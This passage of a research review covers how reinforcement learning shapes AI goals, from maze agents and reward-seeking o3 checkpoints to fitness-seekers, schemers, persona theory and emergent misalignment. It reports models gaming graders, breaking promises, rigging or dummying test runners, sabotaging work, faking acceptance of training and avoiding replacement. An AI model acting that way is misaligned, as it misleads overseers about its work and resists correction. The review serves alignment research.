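If an agent usually chooses red crosses over blue rings, and blue rings over black diamonds, this formula implies that it will choose red crosses over black diamonds even more reliably. The researchers calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs, excluding near-ties. This average covers about 300 agents, including those from a later part of the study. Training had rewarded each agent for only one object at a time, so nothing had forced its choices between unfamiliar objects to be consistent.

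An agent's preferences depended partly on which features were easy for it to learn. An agent trained on red crosses mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mostly pursued red things. Shape generally had more influence than colour. Crosses had the most influence and black had the least, possibly because the walls were also black.

Early goals often survived later training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learned to pursue crosses, but it still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, which the second stage had not rewarded.

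The order of the stages mattered when the two goals shared a feature. Training on red crosses after red diamonds strengthened an agent's preference for red, but left it with a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order could noticeably change an agent's final preferences. When the goals shared no features, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

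### Predicting preferences from history

Brown and Young also developed a method, latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training. An agent's network has 4.8 million weights, but the method represents its values with only ten numbers, $w$. Suppose $\phi$ lists the features of an object, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. The object's value to the agent is then

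$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

The table of numbers $S$ describes how readily agents learn to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects others. The probability that the agent goes to the object, when the alternative is reaching nothing, is

$$\Pi = \frac{e^v}{1 + e^v}$$

The method simulates each stage of training by repeatedly adjusting $w$ to increase

$$J = \Pi + \tau\, h(\Pi)$$

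where $h(\Pi) = -\Pi \log \Pi - (1-\Pi)\log(1-\Pi)$ measures how unpredictable the agent is. The adjustments work like the policy-gradient update described earlier. The first term of $J$ favours reaching the goal. The second favours some unpredictability and stops the value from growing without limit. Together they make the simulated learning stop when $v = 1/\tau$. Brown and Young's best estimate of $\tau$ was 0.698, which gives a final value of about 1.43 and an 81% chance of going to the goal. If there is a second stage of training, it starts from the $w$ that the first stage produced.

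The estimates in $S$ agree with the agents' observed preferences. For example, if all values start at zero, the method predicts that about 87% of the value an agent trained on black crosses places on the goal will come from the goal's shape and 13% from its colour.

Brown and Young measured the fit by comparing the predicted probabilities with how often agents reached each object or neither. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction and larger for worse ones. This part of the study covered 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

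| Method of prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Treat all three outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |
| Use only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
| Use both stages but ignore their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Estimate feature values from each agent's own choices | 0.125 |

The last row shows the best that any method of this kind could do, because it uses the choices that the other methods try to predict. Latent policy gradients came close to this limit with 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. The error was hardly any larger, at 0.153, for training histories not used to choose those numbers. The researchers also chose the numbers using only agents with one stage of training, then applied the method to agents with two. The error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for treating the outcomes as equally likely.

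An agent's whole training history predicted its preferences clearly better than its latest goal did. The order of training added much less, since the method that ignored order did almost as well. Brown and Young suggest that order accounts for a fairly small share of the differences between agents, and that their method may not fully capture the effects of order. Quintin Pope's doubts about the importance of order therefore look partly justified, at least for agents this simple.

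### Why an early value can block a later one

Latent policy gradients resemble a theory of animal learning that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Suppose a rat hears a tone before every meal until it fully expects food. An experimenter then adds a light, so that tone and light both come before the meal. The rat learns little about the light, because the food arrives exactly as the tone led it to expect. Psychologists call this blocking. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, each signal's strength changes by

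$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,(\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

where $V_{\text{total}}$ is how strongly all the signals together predict food, $\lambda$ is the full strength that the food can support, and $\alpha_i$ is how quickly the animal learns about signal $i$. When $V_{\text{total}}$ reaches $\lambda$, there is no prediction error left and learning stops.

The same thing happens in latent policy gradients when an object's value reaches $1/\tau$. In a simplified case, the full value is 1, all features start at 0, and agents learn equally fast about each. An agent trained on red diamonds learns a value of 0.5 for red and 0.5 for diamonds. When it moves on to red crosses, their colour already gives them a value of 0.5, so red and crosses split the remaining 0.5 and gain 0.25 each.

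| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red alone to full value, then red crosses | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows complete blocking. The agent already assigns full value to anything red, so red crosses leave no error to correct and the cross shape gains no value. The middle rows show partial blocking and match what Brown and Young observed. A shared feature grows stronger, a new feature gains less than it otherwise would, and the old shape keeps its value. In this simplified case, training order makes no difference if the goals share no features. Training on blue diamonds and red crosses in either order leaves all four features at 0.5.

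The agents' learning curves fit this explanation. Performance often dropped when the goal changed, but later recovered. Some agents' performance never dropped, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. They were already earning reward, so training had little to change.

In David Udell's account of how early values persist, a person foresees a threat to their values and avoids it. These agents did not need foresight. An early value can limit what an agent learns later because it already produces rewarded behaviour. Something similar might happen if a language model's values already led it to do what later training rewards, but a ten-number description of maze agents is weak evidence about language models.

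### How biases and chance affect goals

These agents' goals depended on more than their training history. Brown and Young's agents favoured shape over colour, but Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The two studies used different networks and images, so neither preference is likely to hold generally.

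Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They noticed that the original experiment shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. After they redesigned the objects to remove this difference, most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

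How the agents saw colour seems to explain this result. They received each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent could find a yellow line in either. An agent that relied on the green grid would miss a red line against a black background but could still see a yellow gem, so it would seem to an observer to like yellow. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made 100 agents choose between red and green lines, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Differences in this choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

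These agents all had the same kind of training and differed only in their random seeds. The seed determined an agent's initial weights and which mazes it saw, so part of the difference between agents came from small variations in experience. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Brown and Young used a single seed for each training history, so they could not measure how much repeated runs of the same training would differ. The success of their predictions suggests that chance did not hide the effect of training history in their mazes, but chance could still have caused some of the remaining error.

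### What nobody measured about methods

The colour experiment comes closest to providing evidence of coupling between method and goal, because the way an agent detected objects seems to have determined which ones it pursued. But the researchers inferred how the agents detected objects mainly from which ones they chose, so the same choices count as evidence of both method and goal. Testing for coupling requires a separate measure of method.

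None of these experiments measured whether agents with stranger methods had stranger goals. AlphaZero's method varied somewhat between runs while its aim stayed the same. Brown and Young's agents had many different goals, but all of them learned the same kind of navigation, and the study did not compare their routes or internal workings. CoinRun is some evidence that goals are independent of methods, because a few misplaced coins changed the agent's goal in a game that still required the same running and jumping. But this shows only that goals can change without much change in the skills a task requires.

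It is also unclear how unhuman the goals were. The maze and CoinRun experiments had no human players for comparison. Most people would recognise a coin as something to collect, but they learned this long before playing the game. Someone who had only been rewarded for reaching yellow lines might well choose a yellow gem over a red line. Chasing pictures of keys the agent already has is a better candidate for an unhuman goal, although the agent could simply have failed to tell the display from the maze.

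A better experiment could use Brown and Young's mazes but vary how agents learn to navigate as well as what they learn to pursue. Some agents might see the whole maze and others only the nearby squares, while both groups trained on the same sequence of goals. Researchers could then compare the agents' routes, mistakes and preferences with those of people playing the same games. Even this experiment would leave out reward itself, a goal that matters for language models. Brown and Young's agents never saw the reward on their screens, so they had little opportunity to form a concept of it, let alone pursue it.

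## Whether reinforcement makes the grader's approval a goal

Unlike those maze agents, a language model has read about exams, scores and AI training before it receives its first reward. It already has a concept of a grader, so reinforcement can strengthen thoughts about what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that beliefs about what its grader rewards guide its behaviour. In one example, a user asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 model for an odd number, but the prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and disregarded the user. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it does not show how common such behaviour is.

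Reward-seeking is a natural candidate for an unhuman value with an unhuman history, because no human upbringing includes millions of automatic scores. It poses a problem for both positions. If reward-seeking grows with the amount of reinforcement, then a model's values depend on the same training that produces strange methods, and the independence position gives no reason to expect that.

Early shard theory instead held, following Turner, that reward is not the optimization target. That claim relied on learners that have no concept of reward when they receive it, like the child reaching for juice. A language model has one, so by the theory's own mechanism, reward should strengthen thoughts about the grader whenever they come before a success. Reward-seeking is therefore stronger evidence against the theory's best-known forecast about AI than against its account of learning.

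### Seeking reward and hacking it

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend, though people often confuse the two. Meinke (2026) illustrates the difference with a few examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A well-known boat-racing program learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points. It was hacking its reward, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. A coding model that could rig its tests, but holds back because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without hacking. If it rigs the tests because it concludes that this would earn more reward, it is doing both. A model that writes the program without considering its score is doing neither.

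OpenAI researchers also study metagaming, which is reasoning about oversight from outside a task's scenario. For example, a model is metagaming when it considers whether a supposed customer's request is really a test. Metagaming does not imply reward-seeking, because the model might then ignore the tester and do what it judges to be right.

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency whose strength can vary between situations. A model might think about graders when writing code, where training scored it constantly, but rely on a habit of satisfying users in ordinary conversation. Shard theory would predict this kind of variation.

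### Why a general strategy can win

Reward, as noted earlier, is one of the few things that very different tasks have in common. *Physics of RL* turns this into a mathematical model. In each training environment, such as a set of coding problems with its own tests, an attempt either includes reasoning about the grader or does not. If $p$ is the probability that it does, the expected reward is

$$R = p\,s_G + (1-p)\,s_L$$

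where $s_G$ is the average reward of attempts that include such reasoning and $s_L$ is the average for the rest. The post calls $s_L$ the local skill, because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may be useless in another. Asking what the grader wants could help in all of them.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the number of environments matters. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 1% of its attempts ($p = 0.01$). These attempts earn an average score of $s_G = 0.8$, and the others earn $s_L = 0.5$. Policy-gradient training raises the log-odds of grader reasoning, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)(s_G - s_L)$. The factor $p(1-p)$ appears because training has few chances to reward a strategy that the model rarely tries. At the start, the product is only $0.0099 \times 0.3$, or about 0.003.

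Meanwhile, practice improves the local skills. Suppose the gap between 0.8 and the local skill shrinks as $0.3\,e^{-t/100}$, where $t$ is training time. Suppose also that strengthening grader reasoning in one environment strengthens it equally in all the others, while local skills do not transfer at all. With $N$ environments,

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = N\,p(1-p)\times 0.3\,e^{-t/100}$$

Solving this shows that the quantity $2z + e^{z} - e^{-z}$ rises by $30N$ over the whole of training, which gives the following results.

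| Number of environments | Attempts with grader reasoning after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 89% |
| 5 | 97% |

With three environments or fewer, the local skills catch up while grader reasoning is still rare, but with four, grader reasoning becomes common early enough to speed up its own growth. By the end, both kinds of attempt earn a reward of 0.8, so a developer could not tell from the rewards alone which kind had become dominant.

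When a model starts with less grader reasoning, it takes more environments for grader reasoning to become the majority strategy. In this example, it takes 34 environments from a starting probability of 0.1% and 334 from 0.01%.

*Physics of RL* uses a more flexible model, in which reasoning about the grader improves with practice and skills transfer partially between environments. Even in a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it has a large early advantage and local habits improve slowly, or if it starts level with them but improves much faster. The critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. The main result is that each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the critical diversity by roughly the same factor. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying similarity showed the same pattern, provided that reasoning about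 the grader helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skills did.

Those conditions may not hold. The post itself calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the neat division of attempts into two kinds. It also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a model that reasons about the grader, although such a model still needs the skill to produce what the grader wants. A reader objected that if reasoning about the grader depends on task skill, training might simply develop that skill. The post argues instead that reward-seeking should win more easily if it benefits from task skill but doesn't improve that skill in return.

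The reader also pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Varied training should favour general strategies of every kind, and the model does not show that reasoning about the grader is the most useful of them. But if training does favour that strategy over the others, it will strengthen an aim along with a method, because working out what the grader will approve is a way both to solve problems and to choose what to pursue.

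### Habits that spread alongside success

A reasoning habit can also spread without helping at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta \bar{x} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, x)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $x$ is 1 for attempts that show a trait and 0 for the rest, $w$ is how strongly selection favours each attempt, and a bar marks an average. Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 attempts mention the grader, and that 60% of these succeed, compared with 40% of the others. Real training moves in much smaller steps, but if it copied only the successes, 12 of the 44 copied attempts, or 27%, would mention the grader. The equation gives the same rise of about 7 points whether mentioning the grader caused the successes or only tended to accompany them.

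The researchers illustrated this with a small simulated policy rewarded for the quality of its actions. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. More talk about graders late in training is therefore weak evidence that a model aims to please them, because it could be a by-product of longer or more careful reasoning.

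A model's initial behaviour also affects what reinforcement produces. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which reinforcement favours strategies the model already uses, much as in the four-environment case above. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that in real language models, behaviour after supervised fine-tuning partly predicted behaviour after reinforcement learning, but some behaviours became much more or less common in between. Combining a behaviour's initial frequency with the advantage the reward function gave it led to better predictions. A related equation for reward, with its constant fitted to a single run, predicted gains that correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

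Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a general framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. Most arguments about why traits spread during training have been qualitative, and they want measurements that can test and compare those arguments.

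### Goals close to reward

A model could also do well in training by pursuing something close to reward instead of reward itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a pattern in the network that favours actions the model predicts will lead to a certain result. Reinforcement strengthens the motivations that lead to rewarded actions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* examines which motivations would do best under this kind of selection.

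Reinforcement could produce at least three kinds of model. A fitness-seeker wants reward or something closely connected with it, such as being the model developers choose to deploy. A schemer wants something else in the long run and earns reward only to gain the influence it needs. A third kind has a jumble of narrower drives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour, which is closest to what shard theory describes. All three could behave almost identically in training, so reward alone cannot determine which one develops.

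Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks simplicity might lead a model to adopt reward as a goal. A single goal that applies everywhere is reinforced everywhere, which could give it an advantage over a jumble of narrower motives. This advantage applies both to fitness-seekers, which want reward for its own sake, and to schemers, which want it as a means to another goal. But a schemer also has to keep track of why it wants reward, and stop pursuing it when something else would serve its real goal better. Training never uses that extra reasoning, so it might disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. The argument is plausible but not strong, because nobody knows how much training favours simple goals. Redwood Research calls it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

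Some fitness-seekers would be much stranger than others. Many kinds of reinforcement learning strengthen an action at time $t$ according to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A model could come to care only about the return on its current action and be indifferent to how its other actions in the same task turn out. When a single reward arrives at the end of a task, as is usual for language models, such a model would behave just like one that wanted a high score for the whole task.

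An influence-seeker would want to stay in use, even if that meant getting less reward. Redwood Research proposes distinguishing influence-seekers from reward-seekers with an honest test, in which developers offer a model real control over its own reward inside a sealed-off environment. A reward-seeker should take the maximum reward even if its developers then replace it, while an influence-seeker should decline to avoid being replaced. The test works only if the model believes the offer. Developers who trained away every model that accepted might also end up with influence-seekers.

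These goals may all be unstable. "Reward" and "episode" have clear meanings in training but not in most other situations, so a system that reflected on its goals might replace them. Redwood Research's later piece *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that recent misbehaviour by AI systems has moved toward fitness-seeking, and that fitness-seeking is therefore worth planning for even though schemers would be harder to defend against at first.

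### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model whose goal is its grader's approval will usually behave the same way as one whose goal is to do the task, so rewarded behaviour cannot show which goal a model has. The model's written reasoning is also unreliable evidence, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed.

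The researchers gave the model new beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and meeting transcripts, that treated a false claim as common knowledge. They did not put the beliefs in the prompt because a capable model might suspect a trick. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party liked, not how AI models behaved, so a copy could not simply imitate behavior it had read about.

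Giving the two parties opposite preferences solved a problem that had spoiled earlier experiments. A model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may guess that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake. If the users are known to want loops, that explanation no longer works. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is the rate at which a copy produces feature $f$ when it believes the grader $G$ wants it and the other party $D$ wants the opposite. The second is the rate when those preferences are reversed. Suppose one copy writes comprehensions in 70% of its programs when it thinks the grader likes them and the users do not, and the other writes them in 40% when it thinks the reverse. The gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model followed the users' preferences more than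 the grader's. Most reported results use the difference in log-odds, because a rate close to 0% or 100% cannot move much further.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its role less thoroughly, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

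### The o3 checkpoints

The main experiment used four checkpoints from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law, which was a control because a coding model is unlikely to give it much weight.

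The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model was not becoming more obedient in general. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but smaller and less consistent on two of the other main sets. The researchers tested whether the trend arose because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or because they reasoned for longer and so had more time to recall them. Neither explanation accounted for the trend.

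The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. In the task about promises, the model could finish a programming job only with a restricted tool, and could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One set of copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the job by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other set, the preferences were swapped.

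| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader wants the job finished | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early checkpoint's on what it thought would earn reward. When it believed the grader valued honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early checkpoint did. Before the researchers added any beliefs, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because they all discussed honesty and made it more prominent. In a second task, where the model faced a penalty unless it falsified regulatory reports, the gap between the two belief conditions was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

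In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated a broken promise as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would only run tests, made the promise and broke it. This is much better evidence of a value than the earlier model's stated plans to make paperclips, because the researchers changed what the model believed and its choices changed too.

### Models that learned to rig tests

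Redwood Research had separately trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to hack their rewards. Both were trained on coding problems, with a reward for any solution that passed the tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its version from before this training. When the choice was between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

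This comes close to the experiment proposed at the start, changing one ingredient of training and measuring methods and values separately. The extra training taught the models a new method, rigging the tests. It also made them more willing to follow the grader's preferences in programming style, although the invented documents never mentioned test files and neither style was a way of cheating. The method and the value developed together, as the coupling position predicts.

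The result gives that position only limited support, because two models are a small sample and one of them, Kimi K2.5, changed only modestly. Redwood Research independently had the impression that Kimi K2.5 absorbed its hacking training less deeply, which fits the smaller increase, but the documents were also about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have been less relevant to a model from another company. Rigging a test is also not an unhuman method, since a dishonest programmer could think of it.

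### How far the findings reach

The o3 results come from unfinished models that lacked safety training. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader suggested that safety training might have taught the model to side with OpenAI's leadership, and that strong official views about quotation marks were too odd for the model to take seriously. The second point does not apply to the honesty experiment, since it is not odd for leaders to want honesty, and neither point explains why the gap grew during training. Still, the lack of safety training limits what the results imply about released models. Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the paper, attributes the better behaviour of finished Claude models to their safety training and expects earlier checkpoints without it to behave much as OpenAI's did.

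Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic has found its models reasoning about graders during training. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers. A monitor that read the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. However, a model can use knowledge of a grader without making the grader's approval its goal.

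In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, as the toy model would suggest, or the documents may not have changed the relevant beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their own procedure many times before it worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. For now, the evidence that ordinary reinforcement increases reward-seeking comes mainly from one run of one model, tested mostly on short programming tasks.

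The measure also cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else, such as protection from retraining, because both would change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader changed. Reading the model's reasoning may not settle which it is. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any mention of reward by speculating at length about what its testers wanted it to think they wanted. Its reasoning could support nearly any interpretation. The distinction matters because any strange value the model has might be the goal that approval serves, rather than approval itself.

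### Whether pleasing a grader is unhuman

People also try to please whoever evaluates them. For example, students learn which arguments a teacher likes, and employees work toward the figures their manager checks even when customers would prefer something else. Human writing describes many such people, so a language model might have learned the habit in pretraining, and reinforcement may only have made it more common. A programmer who heard that the boss preferred single quotation marks would probably use them, much as the late o3 checkpoint did when it believed its grader preferred them.

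Approval may mean something different to a model than it does to a person. People seem to have an inborn desire for the good opinion of others, and most also want what a good mark can bring them, such as a job. A model's grader may be a short program with no opinions, and a good mark brings the model nothing like a career. A person who would break promises to win such a program's approval for its own sake would seem very odd. A model that cared only about the return on a single action would be odder still, since even the most selfish people care about more than their next action.

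The experiments had no human participants, so nobody knows how large the 78-point gap is by human standards. Researchers could pay programmers according to an automatic score and tell one group that the score rewards finished work and another that it rewards honesty, while a manager asks for the opposite. If the programmers' promises depended on the score as much as the late checkpoint's did, the model's vice would be a fairly ordinary human one, despite its very unusual history. That would be evidence against coupling, which requires both the history and the values to be unhuman. A better sign of an unhuman value would be a model that kept pursuing a score when it knew that nobody would see it and nothing would follow from it.

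## Whether values learned from human text survive reinforcement

The idea that rewards bring out habits a model already learned from human text may apply to much more than pleasing graders. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic apply it to nearly everything an AI assistant seems to want. According to their persona selection model, an assistant's values mostly belong to a character that the network learned from human writing to portray.

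### The persona selection model

A pretrained model has to represent the characters whose words and actions it predicts, as the story of Linda and David showed. Marks and colleagues call such a character a persona. The model learns a huge range of personas in pretraining, including real and fictional people and AI systems. Later training consists almost entirely of conversations between a user and an "Assistant". On this theory, that training mainly settles what sort of character the Assistant is.

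The theory predicts how a lesson will spread. Take any response that training favours and ask what sort of person would give it. The Assistant should become more like that person, even in situations that have nothing to do with the lesson. In the simplest version, each training example works as evidence about the Assistant. Suppose a model starts out treating the Assistant as a conscientious programmer with probability 90% and a malicious one with probability 10%. Conscientious programmers leave a serious security hole in 1% of their programs, and malicious ones in 50%. If the Assistant writes a program with such a hole, the probability that it is malicious becomes

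$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.01} \approx 85\%$$

A malicious programmer would probably also lie and give dangerous advice, so the model should become more likely to do both. The numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong as a literal account of training. But it helps explain what happened when researchers added explicit requests for insecure code to the training prompts. The model learned to write the same insecure code without becoming hostile in general. Either kind of programmer would supply insecure code if the user asked for it, so the example is little evidence of the Assistant's character. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praise for real bullying teaches bullying.

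Studies of models' internals give the theory some support. Researchers found a pattern of activity in versions of GPT-4o that had learned a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how badly the model behaved in general. In pretraining text, the same pattern responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Another team found a direction in models' activity that tracks how much they are behaving like an assistant. It existed before assistant training, when it apparently represented helpful human characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes could detect emotions as well in pretrained models as in models later trained to follow instructions. However, patterns inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that later training creates, in which case researchers would overestimate how much a model inherits.

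If the theory is right, a strange reward history should still produce recognisably human values, though not necessarily good ones. Rewarding a model for rigging tests would bring out the character of a cheat, which is common in human writing. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than from unpredictable alien drives. But the available characters also include the machines of science fiction. A model that took on the role of a paperclip maximiser would have an unhuman goal, even though people invented the character.

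The theory also allows a model to have human values but unhuman methods, because the character's intentions could be human even when the computation that carries them out is not. This is closer to the independence position than to coupling. For example, some models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues think the network was trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant and failed, much as an author who doesn't know chemistry might make a fictional chemist misstate the boiling point of water.

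### Goals outside the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. At one extreme, the network might have alien goals of its own and play the Assistant only while that serves them. At the other, it might be like an operating system that runs the character but has no goals of its own. Training could also add a simple mechanism for switching between characters. A network rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to show each user whichever persona held their attention. The network would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas cared about it, which would make engagement a better candidate for an unhuman value than anything a single persona wants.

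In one test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was tossing a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem, a kind of task the model preferred, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained network underlying Claude typically gave each side about 50%. Claude's bias reflected an ordinary humane preference. Portraying the Assistant accurately would not produce this bias, because the user was the one writing. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes.

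Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the theory will remain accurate as reinforcement increases. AlphaZero became goal-directed without any human characters to imitate, so enough reinforcement might build something similar inside a language model. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice the theory becoming less useful, though they did not measure this.

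### How narrow misbehaviour spreads

Much of the persona selection model's appeal comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour makes it misbehave widely. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning models on examples of insecure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a model fine-tuned only on such code could endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny. Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical and financial advice.

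Askin and colleagues tested how far such misbehaviour spreads. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), fine-tuned a separate model on bad responses from each of the 12 combinations, and tested every model on all 12. Misbehaviour spread easily between topics but less so between tasks. This only partly fits the idea of a malicious character, who should misbehave at every task. However, a summary may offer fewer chances to do harm than advice does. Further training on good examples from almost any one combination brought misbehaviour close to zero, whichever task had caused it.

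Askin and colleagues also studied a stranger way for traits to spread, called subliminal learning. In earlier work, a model that trained on number sequences written by an owl-loving model came to prefer owls itself. The persona theory usually asks what sort of person would write a given text, but that does not explain this result, because no reader could tell from the numbers that their author liked owls. The model acquired an ordinary taste in a way that people cannot.

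These experiments used imitation, so they do not show what rewards would do. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning in programming environments from the company's real training. They first told the model about ways to cheat on the tests, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents. After learning to cheat, the model also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to accept its training. An unintended method and bad values developed together, as the coupling position predicts, though the values were those of a human villain.

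Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They gave the models programming-contest problems with three possible cheats, one of which was to end the program with a success signal before the tests could run. Models learned to cheat in most runs, but did not consistently misbehave more broadly. In the runs that relied on documents, four Olmo models that learned to cheat had average misalignment scores between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of this came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, and one model did so 65% of the time. Two of the four models trained on the documents had become more misaligned before any reinforcement, so reinforcement did not cause all of the change.

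Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, the same models as in the test-rigging comparison above, and let them discover cheats during reinforcement. In one environment, the researchers had varied the tests so that no single cheat would always work, but gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always signalled success. It often wrote a remark such as "let's cheat" beforehand.

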